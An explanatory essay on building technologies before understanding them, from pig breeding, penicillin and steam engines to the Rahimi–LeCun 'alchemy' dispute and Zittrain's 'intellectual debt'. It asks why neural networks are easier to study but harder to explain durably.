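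Pig breeders selected for lean, muscular bodies and, without knowing it, made a dangerous mutation more common. Affected pigs could die from the stress of being driven to market. From the 1970s, before anyone knew the cause, breeders could find many of these pigs by giving piglets halothane, which made the affected ones' muscles go rigid. But the test missed most healthy carriers, which could pass the mutation on. In 1991, researchers identified the mutation in a gene that helps control calcium in muscle. This made possible a DNA test that also detected carriers, so breeders could remove the mutation from their herds.

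Animal breeding differs from training a neural network in two ways. Breeders start with a body that has already evolved, with organs such as the heart and lungs whose functions are known, while a network starts from random numbers. Breeding also mostly rearranges existing genes. Penicillin is a closer precedent on the second point. In the 1940s, researchers exposed the mould that makes it to X-rays and ultraviolet light, which changed its genes at random, and kept the strains that produced the most. Manufacturers then grew these strains in large tanks without knowing which changes had raised the yield. The mould was still an organism that had already evolved. Thompson's evolved circuit is closer on both points, since he started with random wiring on a manufactured chip.

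Before neural networks, people had already built useful things without understanding their inner workings, so the claim "essentially unprecedented" is false if it means that this had never happened. The claim is much easier to defend if it means that no manufactured machine in general use had ever been so poorly understood by its makers, because Thompson's circuit was a laboratory experiment and the other precedents are living things.

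### The alchemy dispute

Researchers in machine learning argued about this history years before Amodei's essay. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech at NIPS, a leading AI conference, that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He meant that researchers relied on tricks that worked for reasons they couldn't explain. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* adds that he was complaining about both how the algorithms learn and how the techniques for building them work.

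Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then led AI research at Facebook, argued that engineering has almost always come before theory:

- the telescope before the theory of optics
- the steam engine before thermodynamics
- the aeroplane before aerodynamics
- radio and data communication before information theory
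- the computer before computer science

He explained the pattern by saying that theorists naturally prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He compared criticising engineers for the missing theory to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, and he warned that demanding theory first does harm. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would succeed.

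A 2021 Quanta Magazine column took LeCun's side and called thermodynamics perhaps the best illustration of his point. Others reject his premise. Timothy Nguyen writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that reliable technology typically comes from theoretical understanding and that AI is the exception. Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected in a VentureBeat interview about the same dispute that the earlier engineering rested on natural science.

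Theory has sometimes come before a working technology and sometimes after it. Physicists explained nuclear fission in early 1939, almost four years before the first reactor started in December 1942. The aeroplane is an intermediate case, because the Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a good theory of lift but had already measured the lift of many small wings in a wind tunnel. LeCun's examples show that good engineering can come before theory, but not that a theory always follows, because they include only technologies that were eventually explained.

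In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explain that by "rigor" they mainly meant better experiments, with controls, instead of trying things until a benchmark score goes up. This was a more modest request than a demand for theory, and they didn't want inventors to slow down. Computers round their results, so adding numbers in a different order can slightly alter the sum, and they mention cases in which this was enough to send training to a dramatically different solution. They also correct one of their own examples, which a colleague had traced to an ordinary software bug rather than a mystery of learning. After a change in rounding, a setting of 0.999 became exactly 1, which made the program divide by zero.

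In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi describes the problem as one of teaching. Experts develop good intuitions from years of experiments, but newcomers see only entire models that work or don't. He asks for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let experts pass on what they know.

The history of the steam engine supports Rahimi more than LeCun's remark about Watt suggests. Watt had no theory of thermodynamics, but he worked out where the heat went by studying a small model of an engine. Ferguson also describes how John Smeaton improved Newcomen's engine by methodically testing its operating conditions and the proportions of its parts. Both men did the kind of careful experiments Rahimi wanted, well before Carnot.

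Theory may be more important when people need a guarantee. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a cryptography teacher's response to the dispute, compares the secret codes of earlier centuries to alchemy. People who used those codes knew every step because they had chosen the steps themselves, but they had no reliable way to tell whether a clever enemy could break a code. One well-known method was considered unbreakable for about three centuries, until a Prussian officer, Friedrich Kasiski, published a general way to break it in 1863. Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s let people prove that certain codes are secure under stated conditions. Knowing the purpose of every part of a network, like knowing every step of a code, wouldn't automatically provide a guarantee.

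### Intellectual debt

In 2019, Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, gave the name "intellectual debt" to the habit of using things first and explaining them later. One of his examples is modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake by a mechanism that its leaflet lists as unknown. In his New Yorker essay, he writes that such debt used to be confined to a few areas, such as medicine, where people can make discoveries by trial and error. He expects machine learning to spread it to many more.

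Zittrain accepts that relying on unexplained answers is often worthwhile, and that it would be foolish to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody can explain how it works. But he thinks people should keep track of where they rely on such answers, because without a theory they don't know when to stop trusting them. For instance, students at MIT painted a plastic turtle so that Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle from every angle. The classifier's high accuracy on ordinary photographs had not revealed this weakness.

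Zittrain also worries about how unexplained things interact. A doctor with 10 drugs of unknown mechanism has 45 possible pairs to check for harmful interactions, and a doctor with 20 drugs has 190. Zittrain expects similar trouble as machine-learning systems start to use each other's outputs. His example, which involved no machine learning, is of two Amazon booksellers who used simple pricing rules in 2011. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and a used book about flies ended up at over $1.7 million. Each rule was easy to understand on its own, but apparently neither seller had considered their combined effect.

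The comparison with debt is inexact because a borrower knows how much is left to pay, while nobody knows how much explanation is enough. Zittrain dates the explanation of aspirin to 1995, when researchers published the three-dimensional structure of the enzyme after an aspirin-like drug had disabled it, showing in atomic detail how the drug works. But 1971 is also a reasonable date, because Vane's experiment that year identified the process that aspirin blocks.

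Someone also has to be able to work out the missing explanations. Park argues that a shortage of such people is the real danger for the United States, which he thinks is letting its supply of mathematicians run down just as AI makes their skills more important. His essay mainly argues for funding mathematics, but he would also give independent experts their own access to the most capable models, most of which belong to a few companies. Carnot's story supports part of this case, since an explanation is of little use until enough people can recognise it. His book lay almost unnoticed for 25 years, and the preface to an English edition notes that the leading scientists of his time hadn't understood his principles.

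Park's main example also shows that a network, unlike a pill, sometimes gives answers with evidence that people can judge independently. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into more familiar language. They could check the proof without knowing how the network had found it, but most advice, predictions and decisions don't come with a proof.

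### Easier to study, harder to keep up with

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than living things. Vane had to work with tissue taken from an animal, and the team that studied anaesthetics in 2003 had to create a new line of mice to change one protein. No two animals are the same, and nobody can put a patient through the same operation twice to see what a different drug would have done. With an open model, a researcher can make that kind of comparison in seconds. Amodei recommends the field to neuroscientists because data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. Ball thinks the computations in a large model are almost as intricate as the chemistry of a cell, but that researchers who study models already have the kind of information most natural sciences struggle to get.

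Network research is likely to move faster than physiology under these conditions, and on single questions it already does. Researchers needed 72 years to find out how aspirin relieves pain, but within months of Claude 3.5 Haiku's release, others had a detailed account of how it adds 36 and 59. But the speed of single experiments may not be the main limit. Southern's pressure curves were accurate and plentiful for decades before anyone had the ideas to make full use of them.

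Language models are much harder to explain than some earlier technologies because they are used for so many different tasks. Aspirin had only a few effects to explain, and the discovery that it blocks one process accounted for most of them. Engines had one job, so Carnot could ask how well any engine could possibly do it. People use the same language model to write letters, find faults in programs and discuss their symptoms. There may be no single mechanism behind these abilities, in which case an explanation of how a model adds two numbers won't help explain how it gives medical advice.

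Networks also change much faster than engines or drugs. A Newcomen engine pictured in Ferguson's article pumped water at an English colliery from 1791 until 1918, so anyone who had learned how it worked could use that knowledge for a lifetime. Chemists still make the same aspirin molecule that Bayer sold in 1899. Mistral AI released Large 3 in December 2025 and opened a preview of its successor ten months later. If an explanation takes a year and applies to only one model, the model may be out of use before the explanation is finished.

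Engineers dealt with incomplete knowledge of steam partly by limiting what people could do with it. In the 1860s, Alfred Holt had to convince Britain's Board of Trade that higher steam pressures were safe before he could use them on his ships to China. Such limits give people time to understand a technology only if they learn about it faster than it changes.

An explanation is more useful if it still holds after the technology it was developed for is replaced. Carnot's applied to every heat engine, so it still held when engineers replaced steam with petrol and diesel. Some findings about neural networks may last in the same way. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every model they examined with more than one layer, and engineers already use the same rules for setting the learning rate on small and large networks. But networks trained on the same task, modular addition, learned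 several different methods. Nobody knows yet how much of what researchers learn about one large model will still be true of the next.
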